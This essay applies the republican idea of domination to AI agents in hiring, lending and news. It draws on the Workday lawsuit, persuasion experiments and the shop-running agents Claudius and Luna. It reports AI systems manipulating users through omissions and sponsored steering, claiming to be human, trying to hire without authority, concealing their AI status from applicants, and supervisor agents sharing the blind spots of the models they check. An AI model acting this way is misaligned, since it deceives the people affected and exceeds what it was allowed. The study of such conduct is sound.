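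The results for age are more worrying. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older applicants after the later training, and the change across all ten was 3.6 percentage points. The finished models excluded 20.1% of older profiles and 14.5% of younger ones. For Olmo, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, Bone and colleagues traced the change to the stage in which the model learns from example answers. That stage also produced the largest improvement in its ability to match people to jobs.

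Presumably none of the developers intended its model to avoid older people. If a staffing firm told Robin to "pick good people", avoiding older people would be one of the criteria the model added without being asked, and switching to a competitor's model would often not remove it. That alone is weak evidence that the models have a will, because they may only be predicting what employers want.

If ten firms rent ten models that all mark Dana down for her age, she may be no better off than if they had all rented the same one. But no single agent has power over all ten applications, and the models have no plan to exclude her. Her complaint would be against the firms, the developers whose similar training methods may have produced the bias, and the regulators who allowed the firms and developers to do this.

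### How many refusals software makes alone

Surveys of employers usually measure whether they use AI, which reveals little about who makes the decision. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2021 report finding that over 90% of American employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants. Harvard Business School produced it with Accenture, a consulting firm that sells technology services to employers. Bone and colleagues cite British figures from the recruitment trade press that put the share of companies using AI for hiring at 62%. Such surveys would count a company as a user whether its recruiters read every application in the order the software suggests or never look below the top ten.

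The number of applications better indicates how much people can review. Positions in the pymetrics data attracted an average of 2,404 applications each. At two minutes an application, one recruiter would need 80 hours to read them all. Bommasani and colleagues consider this infeasible and assume that employers rarely looked again at anyone the software had not recommended, but they had no data on what hiring managers did. Recruiters with fewer applications may defer less to the software. The same paper cites research in which such recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of people ranked in the bottom half.

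Employers can also buy screening software without turning it on. A group of rejected applicants is suing over AI features in Workday's recruitment software, which is among the most widely used in the United States. Workday says that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers they applied to had enabled one of those features. It made this claim in its legal defence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday also argues that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not an employer had turned the features on.

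Workday fairly offers this as a reason to doubt that its software caused the rejections. It also suggests that rejected applicants learn little. If silence from a recruiter looks the same as silence from a machine, Dana can't tell whether to appeal, or to whom.

### Interviewers that do not decide

The clearest case of language-model agents already working in hiring is interviewing. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign about 70,000 applicants to an AI voice agent, a human interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview alongside a standardised test and decided whom to hire.

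*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* reports that applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by people, or 112 offers for every 100. Professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. The number of people who started work and stayed at least a month rose by 18%. The main comparison covers 53,660 applications, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but they all came through one provider, in one labour market and for one family of jobs.

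eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. It also reports that technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and that recruiters needed about twice as long to review notes from the AI interviews. The extra time burdens the employer, though it may be good for applicants if recruiters spent it reading what people had said.

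In this experiment, the agent rejected nobody. Jabarian and Henkel aptly call such agents "information-collection technologies" in the abstract of a 2026 version of the paper. But an interviewer can affect a decision it does not make. If the agent gave Dana no chance to explain her career break, the recruiter would read an accurate transcript of an interview that was unfair to her. To test for this, an assessor could have actors give the same answers under different names and work histories, and compare the questions the agent asks them.

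Other employers have given software more of the recruiter's job. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on interviews that applicants record without an interviewer, and notes that AI algorithms are now widely used to assess such recordings. If a recruiter sees only the score, the software may decide who proceeds, as pymetrics does. An agent that conducted the interview, scored it and sent the rejection would have both the voice agent's discretion and pymetrics' power to screen out applicants.

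### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are also considering who makes the decision when software recommends it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and got none of them. He sued Workday in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), some of the rejections allegedly arrived within hours. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruitment system in 2024 and received more than 27 million offers.

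Those figures show how many people pass through the system, but not how many its AI assessed. One of the disputed features compares the skills in a job posting with those in a CV and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants whom a recruiter might consider. According to the judge's summary in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the complaint also alleges that the company's screening tools incorporate pymetrics.

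Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", but in July 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers. "Agent" here is a legal term for someone who acts on another's behalf, and it refers to the company, not its software. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes the judge's reasoning that, according to the allegations, the software was not "simply implementing in a rote way" the employers' criteria, but took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

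Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains that the legal claim against Workday covers what the company's own AI does, but not screening on criteria that an employer chose. This distinction is close to the one between giving an AI a checklist and telling it to "pick good people". A court may therefore have to work out how much of a rejection came from Workday's AI and how much from the employer's criteria. Workday says that employers switch on and configure the features themselves, which would make it hard to give one answer for all employers.

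In May 2025 the judge let the age claim proceed on behalf of a group that other applicants could join, and more than 15,000 have joined. She reasoned in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* that the applicants shared a central question, whether the recommendation system disadvantaged people over 40, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring such claims under federal age discrimination law.

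In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent much larger groups in claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed the request in November and asked the judge to break up the existing age-discrimination group, arguing that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people in it. Bot Mutiny reports that the judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminates.

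A victory for Mobley would establish that a vendor can be responsible for what its software contributes to a hiring decision, but not that the software has a will. The judge has already rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, and the remaining claims concern effects, which don't require proof that anyone intended them. A system that compares skills in two documents could easily disadvantage older people without pursuing any aim.

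### Credit and the duty to give reasons

Another lawsuit could give job applicants some of the protections that borrowers have. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* tests whether the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that score applicants with AI (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*). The act lets people see the file that a reporting agency keeps on them and dispute mistakes in it. If it covers hiring scores, people like Dana would have an external check, because they could see what information the software had given employers about them.

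Lenders have relied on shared scores for much longer than employers have. The shared-model calculation is slightly different for lenders because they can apply different cut-offs to the same score. Suppose three lenders reject the bottom 30%, 50% and 70% of applicants. If they judged people independently, all three would reject about 10% of applicants (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7). If they use the same score, anyone the most lenient lender rejects will also be rejected by the other two, so 30% of applicants are shut out by all three. People who pass only with the most lenient lender can still borrow but may have to pay a higher rate, which an assessor who counted only refusals would miss.

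A traditional scorecard adds or subtracts points for facts such as missed payments, and the lender decides how many points are enough. A low score can shut someone out of borrowing almost everywhere, and in the SCHUFA ruling the court recognised that producing a score can amount to making the decision. But like any fixed formula, the scorecard is still a tool of whoever designed it or set the cut-off.

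A lender could add a language model without giving it the final decision. The model might read Dana's bank statements and fill in the figures that the scorecard uses. Suppose her sister sends her money every month. If the lender lets the model decide whether that money is income, a gift or a loan, it gives the model discretion over the result, even though the scorecard's formula has not changed. The fixed-instructions test can measure that discretion too, by counting how many approvals change when a different model replaces it.

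In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons from the lender. A lender that uses a scorecard can list the items on which the applicant lost the most points. If a language model made the decision, it could write an equally clear explanation, but that explanation might not describe what actually affected the result.

The assessor can test the stated reasons by taking 100 refused applications, correcting the problem named in each letter, and rerunning them. Almost any improvement might help a borderline applicant, so the assessor also goes back to the original 100 and makes a similar-sized improvement to something the letters did not mention. If 60 succeed after the first change and 55 after the second, the stated reasons mattered hardly more than the unstated ones. If Dana's letter cited her short time in her current job, but the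 model refused her because of her career break, she could wait another year, reapply, and be refused again.

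## Measuring control over information

A chatbot could mislead Dana as badly as an inaccurate refusal letter, without deciding anything about her application. Suppose she gives up on Robin's firm and asks a chatbot which other agencies in the city place payroll clerks. A second agency would gladly take her, but if the chatbot leaves it out and she never hears of it elsewhere, it is as unavailable to her as if it had closed.

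In a passage that Hamilton quotes, Pettit says a free person faces no doorkeeper who can close a door, "or jam it, or conceal it". A chatbot conceals the second agency if it omits it, and nearly does so if it lists it ninth. The chatbot misrepresents the option if it says the agency never takes people with career breaks.

### Error, persuasion and deception

The chatbot might find an old web page and wrongly tell Dana that the second agency has closed. Pettit holds that interference has to be knowing, whereas Philippe Van Parijs thinks people can interfere without knowing it. Hamilton gives the example of a passenger who takes a stranger's favourite seat on the Metro several stops before she boards. He spoils her plan but does her no injustice. On Pettit's view, an honest mistake by the chatbot isn't interference, however much it harms Dana.

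Honest persuasion isn't interference either. If the chatbot gives Dana true and relevant reasons to prefer one agency, she still has the same options and probably understands them better. Deception and manipulation do count as interference. The chatbot could manipulate Dana without saying anything false, by writing three warm paragraphs about one agency and one flat sentence about the other.

| What the chatbot does | Is it interference? | How an assessor could check |
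|---|---|---|
| Says the agency has closed, relying on an old page | No, it is an error | Supply the current page and see whether the claim disappears |
| Argues truthfully for a rival agency | No, it is persuasion | Check the claims, and ask for the case for the other agency |
| Says the agency has closed, although its search results show it is open | Yes, if it has registered those results | Repeat the question, and see whether the claim depends on an instruction or an aim |
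| Leaves the agency out, or plays it down, to steer Dana elsewhere | Yes, it is concealment or manipulation | Remove the reason to steer her and compare the answers |

A low error rate, like any clean record, doesn't rule out domination.

### How many people ask, and how many check

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports a total of 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet said in October 2026 that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. We can't add the two figures because many people use both products and the companies count over different periods.

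Far fewer people rely on chatbots for news. In the Reuters Institute's *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of respondents had used one for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% called AI their main source. Weekly use ranged from 4% in the UK to 14% in South Korea. The survey covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford.

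Among respondents who use chatbots for news, 42% said they always or often clicked through to the original source, according to GIJN, a network for investigative journalists. Only about 10% of respondents use chatbots for news, so those who regularly click through make up about 4% of all respondents, compared with 19% for search engines. These figures rely on people's memories of their own habits, and people may exaggerate how carefully they check.

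The survey question excluded the AI summaries that appear above search results, which people see without choosing to consult a chatbot. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Google users can't opt out of them. About a third of people who use chatbots for news also ask them to help evaluate sources, so a biased chatbot could mislead them about a story and then about which newspapers to trust on it.

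Press Gazette reports that a fifth of respondents trust chatbots' answers, while 37% trust the news in general. But the Reuters Institute found that trust was quite high among people who use chatbots for news. These are the people a chatbot can mislead.

### What news audits find

In *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union reported on an audit led by the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, major inaccuracies in 20%, and serious sourcing problems in 31%. Sourcing problems make an answer harder to check but don't necessarily make it false.

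In May 2026, the company Forum AI audited newer models by putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

Other tests use claims that someone is deliberately spreading. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions the chatbots refused to answer fell from 31% to zero, according to The Decoder. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that developers had also given the chatbots access to the web, which improved some answers and worsened others.

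In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to correct the story most of the time.

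Search is a useful comparison because many people would otherwise use it. Someone who switches from search links to a chatbot may end up better informed about such stories, even if the chatbot is wrong a quarter of the time.

Most of the mistakes these audits found are probably errors in Pettit's sense. But when a government publishes false stories and a chatbot repeats them, the government is misrepresenting the facts through the chatbot, whether or not the chatbot's developer knows. NPR also describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers think the Chinese government's control over the media has influenced the answers. If so, the answers partly reflect the will of a government that neither built nor operates the models.

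### How well chatbots persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 AI models. The model tried to persuade them of a view on one of 707 political issues, and they rated their agreement with that view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the average conversation moved participants 9.4 points towards the model's side. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would move them 15.9 points.

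Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence worked much better, but it could make the model less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccuracy doesn't seem to explain why the instruction worked, though. When the researchers told another model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

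In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then compared AI with elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of preparation, but the AI still moved people 4.6 points further. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

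The AI was also better than professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Conversations in the first of these experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and real campaigns would struggle to hold people's attention that long without paying them. A chatbot that people consult every day wouldn't have that problem, and could repeat its arguments before the effect wore off.

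In both sets of trials, researchers told the models what to argue, so the results show how well a model can serve someone else's aim. Much of what the models said was ordinary argument, which isn't interference. The 2026 trials are still a reason for concern, because the number of false claims a persuader made was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). A company that knows an instruction makes its chatbot say many false things about people's options, and keeps the instruction because it works, can hardly call the results an honest mistake.

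### Steering what people buy

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether a chatbot could change what people choose. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The table shows the average score.

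| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

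The models rarely made things up. They praised the sponsored books lavishly, but praise did not predict which conversations ended with someone choosing a sponsored book. The best predictors were adding doubts and warnings to the other books and describing them flatly. The models chose their own tactics in each conversation, so this doesn't prove that disparaging the other books caused the choices. If it did cause them, a chatbot could steer Dana between agencies in the same way without telling her a lie she could check.

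In the fixed-instructions test, replacing one model with another made no significant difference. Adding the instruction to promote sponsored books, however, raised their share from 26.8% to 61.2%. The power therefore belonged to whoever wrote the instruction, which in this experiment was the researchers.

The chatbots with neutral instructions described sponsored and unsponsored books in much the same way, but they could still have favored some kinds of books over others. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so a model biased against romance novels would have played them down equally often in both groups, and the comparison would not have revealed the bias.

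Companies are already selling advertising in AI answers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended adverts to its AI summaries in 2025 and that OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in January 2026. It also describes an earlier test of 23 models. When their instructions mildly encouraged it, most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

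An advertiser could also influence what a user does after reading an accurate and balanced answer. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) gives the example of sponsored follow-up questions, which can lead the user towards whatever the advertiser has paid to promote. The search company Perplexity tried these and has reportedly dropped them. On Pettit's account, a suggestion that Dana can see and ignore leaves her options intact. It starts to look like manipulation if the system hides who paid for it.

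### Comparing, switching and noticing

People can protect themselves by comparing a chatbot's answer with other sources if they have the time and a reason to. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books elsewhere, so the chatbot's influence might be weaker on people who are free to check. But people may check less carefully at home than in a study.

If only one company's chatbot is biased, users can easily switch to another. Switching helps much less if several companies sell the same kind of promotion, because all five models in the book experiment steered people about equally well when instructed to.

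Omissions are harder to deal with because they leave nothing to check. Dana can ring the second agency if the chatbot says it has closed, but she won't know to ring an agency the chatbot never mentions. In the book experiment, even when the chatbot openly promoted books, only 22.3% of people reported any bias, but those who did were right about 80% of the time when they named the promoted books.

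Users can sometimes avoid the bias by adding a short request to their prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* tested such requests, and the most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. This helps only people who already suspect bias, and it may stop working if companies instruct their models to resist it, so it protects users less than an independent audit or an enforceable rule would.

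Lawmakers have begun to consider such rules. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) reports that the US senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about their advertising safeguards and introduced a bill to ban chatbot advertising to minors. But "Sponsored" labels alone would offer little protection, since more than half of the people who saw them in the book experiment still chose a sponsored book.

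*Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* replies to the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, who objects that personalisation and joint reasoning are not enough to protect people from manipulation by bad actors. Republicans should agree with Queloz, because even if a chatbot knew Dana well and reasoned through her decisions with her, she would still depend on whoever could change it.

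An assessor could measure how much a chatbot's omissions matter by listing every employment agency in a city from a business register, asking the chatbot about agencies in a hundred different ways, and counting how often it names each one. Suppose it leaves out one agency 90 times. If 30% of the city's job-seekers rely on the chatbot, and two-thirds of them would otherwise have found the agency through an ordinary search, the omission hides the agency from 18% of job-seekers (0.3 × 0.9 × 2/3). If 3% relied on the chatbot, the figure would be 1.8%. The assessor therefore needs to know how many job-seekers in that city rely on the chatbot, which can't be worked out from its total number of users worldwide.

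### One power or a billion small ones?

Someone could argue that a chatbot with a billion users has one enormous power, because its conversations come from the same model and usually the same standing instructions, so a slight slant can affect all of them. Suppose a tenth of an electorate of ten million ask a chatbot about the candidates, and it switches 2% of them from one leading candidate to the other. Those 20,000 voters change the gap between the two candidates by 40,000 votes, yet none of them would see anything remarkable on rereading their own conversation. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that policymakers are wrong to treat such systems like ordinary products or platforms, because the most advanced ones have become centres of power themselves.

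The case for treating the copies of a model as many small powers is that their conversations are separate. The copy talking to Dana can mislead her, but it has no access to what another copy is telling her neighbour and can't make plans with it. Models' preferences also vary with the task and the wording, so the copies may pursue different goals and are at most a potential team.

The developer has a single power, because it can change the model or its instructions for everyone at once. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The chatbot's own power is better understood as many small powers, unless its copies share an aim that leads them all to slant their answers the same way. An assessor looking for such an aim would have to compare thousands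 of conversations, because one biased answer could easily be an accident.

Whether we count the copies as one power or many, each can mislead only the person it is talking to. But a slant they share leaves Dana worse off, because checking with other people protects her less. If she asks her neighbour about agencies and he has consulted the same chatbot, his answer will seem to confirm what the chatbot told her.

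### Whose aims shape the answers

Companies changed what their AI tells people after a test by NPR. When NPR shared the questions that AI summaries in Microsoft's Bing had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Google said that some of its responses had also been updated, but didn't say whether anyone had corrected them individually.

The change was probably an improvement, since a false summary is worse than none. But it also shows that a company can withdraw an answer from everyone who asks a particular question, and it could do the same with a true answer that embarrassed an advertiser.

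The journalists had no authority over Microsoft, but they could embarrass it. Pettit allows that social norms and the fear of losing esteem can sometimes restrain the powerful well enough without a law. This check works when the fault is visible and the critic has an audience. Dana has no audience, and if a chatbot leaves out the second agency, a journalist may have nothing to notice.

Developers can also change answers without meaning to. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4o. They thought the versions were similar in size, but OpenAI had trained them differently in the later stages. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The trials don't show whether OpenAI intended either change. If it didn't, many people may have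 received less accurate arguments without anyone deciding that they should.

Some slants may come from the model's own preferences, such as the selective appeals to neutrality that Slama and colleagues found in advice about donations. These appeals would be deceptive only if the model had registered that it was applying neutrality unevenly.

An assessor could test Dana's chatbot for a similar slant by removing all sponsorship and giving it descriptions of invented agencies that differ only in whether they specialise in older workers. If the chatbot keeps adding warnings to the agencies that do, the assessor can tell it to treat all the agencies equally, just as the firm could tell Robin to ignore career breaks. If it then drops the old warnings, invents new ones and assures Dana that it has no favourites, it is misrepresenting her options to pursue an aim that its operator has told it to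 give up.

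## Judging whole systems: six kinds of deployed agent compared

If a chatbot kept steering Dana away from certain agencies after its operator told it to stop, it would have an aim of its own. It might still have little power over her if she also used a search engine and knew people in the trade. To judge a system, an assessor has to combine the results for all four features, and those results have to concern the same system and decision.

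### A grading scale

| Feature | Absent | Partial | Present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting memory and goals | Nothing from one session affects the next | It keeps records, so it could hold an aim, but its known aims come from its operator or user | It pursues an aim in new sessions after its operator has withdrawn it |
| Preferences that hold across personas | They change or reverse with the prompt, or the system makes no choices | They keep the same direction, but give way when the operator says so | They survive new personas, new tasks and an instruction to stop |
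| Freedom from human review | Someone effectively reviews each decision | Someone effectively reviews some decisions, or sees only part of what matters | Most decisions take effect without effective review |
| Control over jobs, credit or information | People it turns away lose little | They lose something they need, but few people are affected or most have alternatives | Many people need what it controls and have few other ways to get it |

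Only aims and preferences about how to treat people count. An agent that insists on a tidy database gets no credit for its persistence.

Each grade also needs a note on how strong the evidence is. Evidence is *strong* if outsiders examined the deployed system's records or tested a copy of it, and *moderate* if it comes from the company that runs the system or from people who watched it work. It is *weak* if the assessor inferred the grade from tests of the underlying model, public documents or advertising. If there is hardly any evidence, the assessor should enter "unknown", because "absent" would reward companies for keeping quiet.

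### Why the grades do not add up

It is tempting to score each feature 0, 1 or 2 and add up the points. Consider three invented systems:

| System | Memory and goals | Preferences | Freedom from review | Control | Sum | Combined grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed credit formula that every lender uses | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| A stubborn model in a sealed laboratory | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
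| A recruitment agent in a city with several agencies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The credit formula, the laboratory model and the recruitment agent all score 4, but they have little in common. The credit formula has great power but no will, so borrowers should direct their complaint at whoever wrote it or chose to use it. The laboratory model threatens nobody because it has no power, although it does have a will. Only the recruitment agent has at least some of each quality that lasting domination requires.

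The combined grade comes from a different rule:

combined = min( max(memory and goals, preferences), freedom from review, control )

Either lasting goals or stable preferences can give an agent a will, so the rule takes the higher of those two grades. It then takes the lowest of the three grades that remain, because strength in one condition can't make up for the lack of another. If an agent has some other hold over people's basic liberties, such as a store of their private letters, the assessor should grade that instead of control over jobs, credit or information.

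A combined grade of "partial" means that no condition is plainly missing, so the system may or may not dominate people. It doesn't mean that the system dominates them to some degree. The rule also means that some gaps in the evidence don't matter. For example, if an agent clearly has no power over anyone, we can conclude that it doesn't dominate people without knowing its preferences.

### The six systems

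The table grades each system on one decision, with the strength of the evidence in brackets.

| System | Decision | Memory and goals | Preferences | Freedom from review | Control | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistant with memory | What to tell users about their options | Partial (moderate) | Partial (weak) | Partial (weak) | Partial (moderate) | Partial |
| Coding agent on auto-approval | Which commands to run | Partial (weak) | Unknown | Present (moderate) | Absent (moderate) | Absent |
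| Always-on personal agent | What to do with its owner's accounts | Partial (moderate) | Unknown | Partial (moderate) | Absent (weak) | Absent |
| Applicant screener with a fixed formula | Whom to recommend | Absent (strong) | Absent (strong) | Present (weak) | Partial (strong) | Absent |
| Shop-running agent | Whom to dismiss | Partial (moderate) | Partial (weak) | Absent (moderate) | Partial (moderate) | Absent |
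| Diella | Who wins public contracts | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A consumer assistant such as ChatGPT is the only one of the six with a combined grade of "partial". It remembers its users, and the models behind such products have steered advice towards recipients they prefer. Users read every answer but can't see what it leaves out. A great many people consult these assistants, though most still have other ways to find a job or follow the news. The preference grade is the most likely to change, because researchers tested the models without the finished product's memory and standing instructions.

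A coding agent on auto-approval, such as Claude Code, does more without human review than any other system in the table for which we have good figures. But it mostly decides how to change its user's own files, and no stranger needs its permission for anything. That is enough to reject, for now, the claim that it is a candidate for dominating people, even though we don't know whether it has stable preferences.

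An always-on personal agent such as OpenClaw or a Dot can wake itself up and act on stored notes. It could do its owner a lot of harm, but the owner can read or delete the notes, or turn the agent off. Other people have less protection. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) mentions an agent that removed someone from a gym waiting list in Australia because the gym's software allowed it. Losing a place on that list is closer to losing a seat in a café than to losing a job, so the control grade is still "absent". The grade would rise if such agents could remove people from a waiting list for housing.

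The applicant screener in the table is pymetrics. It could turn the same person away from several employers, but rarely from all of them, so its control is "partial". Its preferences are stable because it applies a fixed formula, which doesn't choose anything, so both grades for a will are "absent".

### Agents that run shops

Some agents already hire people and recommend their dismissal. The experiments began small in 2025, when Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, put a version of Claude called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Claudius lost money, was persuaded by staff to sell tungsten cubes at a loss, and claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

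Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The business expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. Claudius chose the stock and set the prices, but it could not pay suppliers, so every purchase had to go through a person. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed down after another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

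Seymour Cash was supposed to make Claudius more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved requests for financial leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, which gave up an item's whole price rather than part of it. Seymour and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, which kept giving away money in both roles that it was supposed to earn.

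This generosity looks a little like a preference that holds across personas and reappears in another form when someone blocks it. But Anthropic suspects that it came from training the model to be helpful, so it may partly reflect the developer's aim. The unwise discounts also became less common, partly because of better prompts and partly because customers grew tired of pressing for deals, so some of the generosity may have been a response to pressure. A rating of "partial", on weak evidence, seems about right.

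Seymour also shows the risk of having one agent supervise another that runs on the same model. Anthropic notes that Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots for this reason. Dana would similarly gain very little if Robin's firm appointed a second copy of Robin to check the first one's refusals.

In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and a leased shop in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the products, prices and opening hours, advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. The lab put another agent, Mona, in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona arranged the electricity, secured permits for outdoor seating and placed job adverts, but also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves.

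Both agents had poor memories. Mona forgot what it had ordered once the record fell outside its context window. Business Today (2026) adds that Mona worked in cycles of about half an hour and was dormant in between. Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening and had to email every employee to ask if someone could come in. A manager with these limits would find it hard to sustain a campaign against anyone.

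### Who fired the shop worker?

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, probably the first time an AI boss had done so. Luna had written a staff handbook. According to TechFeed's summary, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal. Luna then forgot the handbook, and when one worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, it formally recorded only six of the late arrivals.

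The lab eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. It agreed to dismissal only after a person told it about earlier warnings and prompted it further. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Without the lab's prompts, Luna would probably have kept the worker on, as it had for months. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, thinks a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner. The lab could test the prompts' effect by giving copies of Luna the same attendance record, leaving out one prompt at a time, and counting how many still recommend dismissal. It would also have to say which model it used, since The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Opus 4.8.

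The lab could also overrule Luna. It formally employs all the staff and guarantees their pay, so nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. One of the remaining workers told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". He doesn't sound afraid of Luna, and the lab's protections give him little reason to be.

Luna had more freedom in hiring. It offered some people work after a single call of five to 15 minutes, and turned down computer science students because they had no retail experience. It sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. Luna said that being an AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", because it would put good applicants off.

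On Pettit's account, that could be interference, since Luna knowingly withheld a fact that mattered to the people deciding whether to work there. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index also don't disclose by default that they are AI. But Luna concealed the fact to fill its vacancies, which served the goal the lab had given it. And an applicant whom Luna misled or rejected could apply to any other shop in San Francisco.

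So people reviewed Luna's dismissal decisions, which mattered a good deal to one worker. Its hiring decisions got less review, but they also mattered less to the people it turned away. Combining the high stakes of dismissal with the lighter review of hiring would greatly overstate Luna's power.

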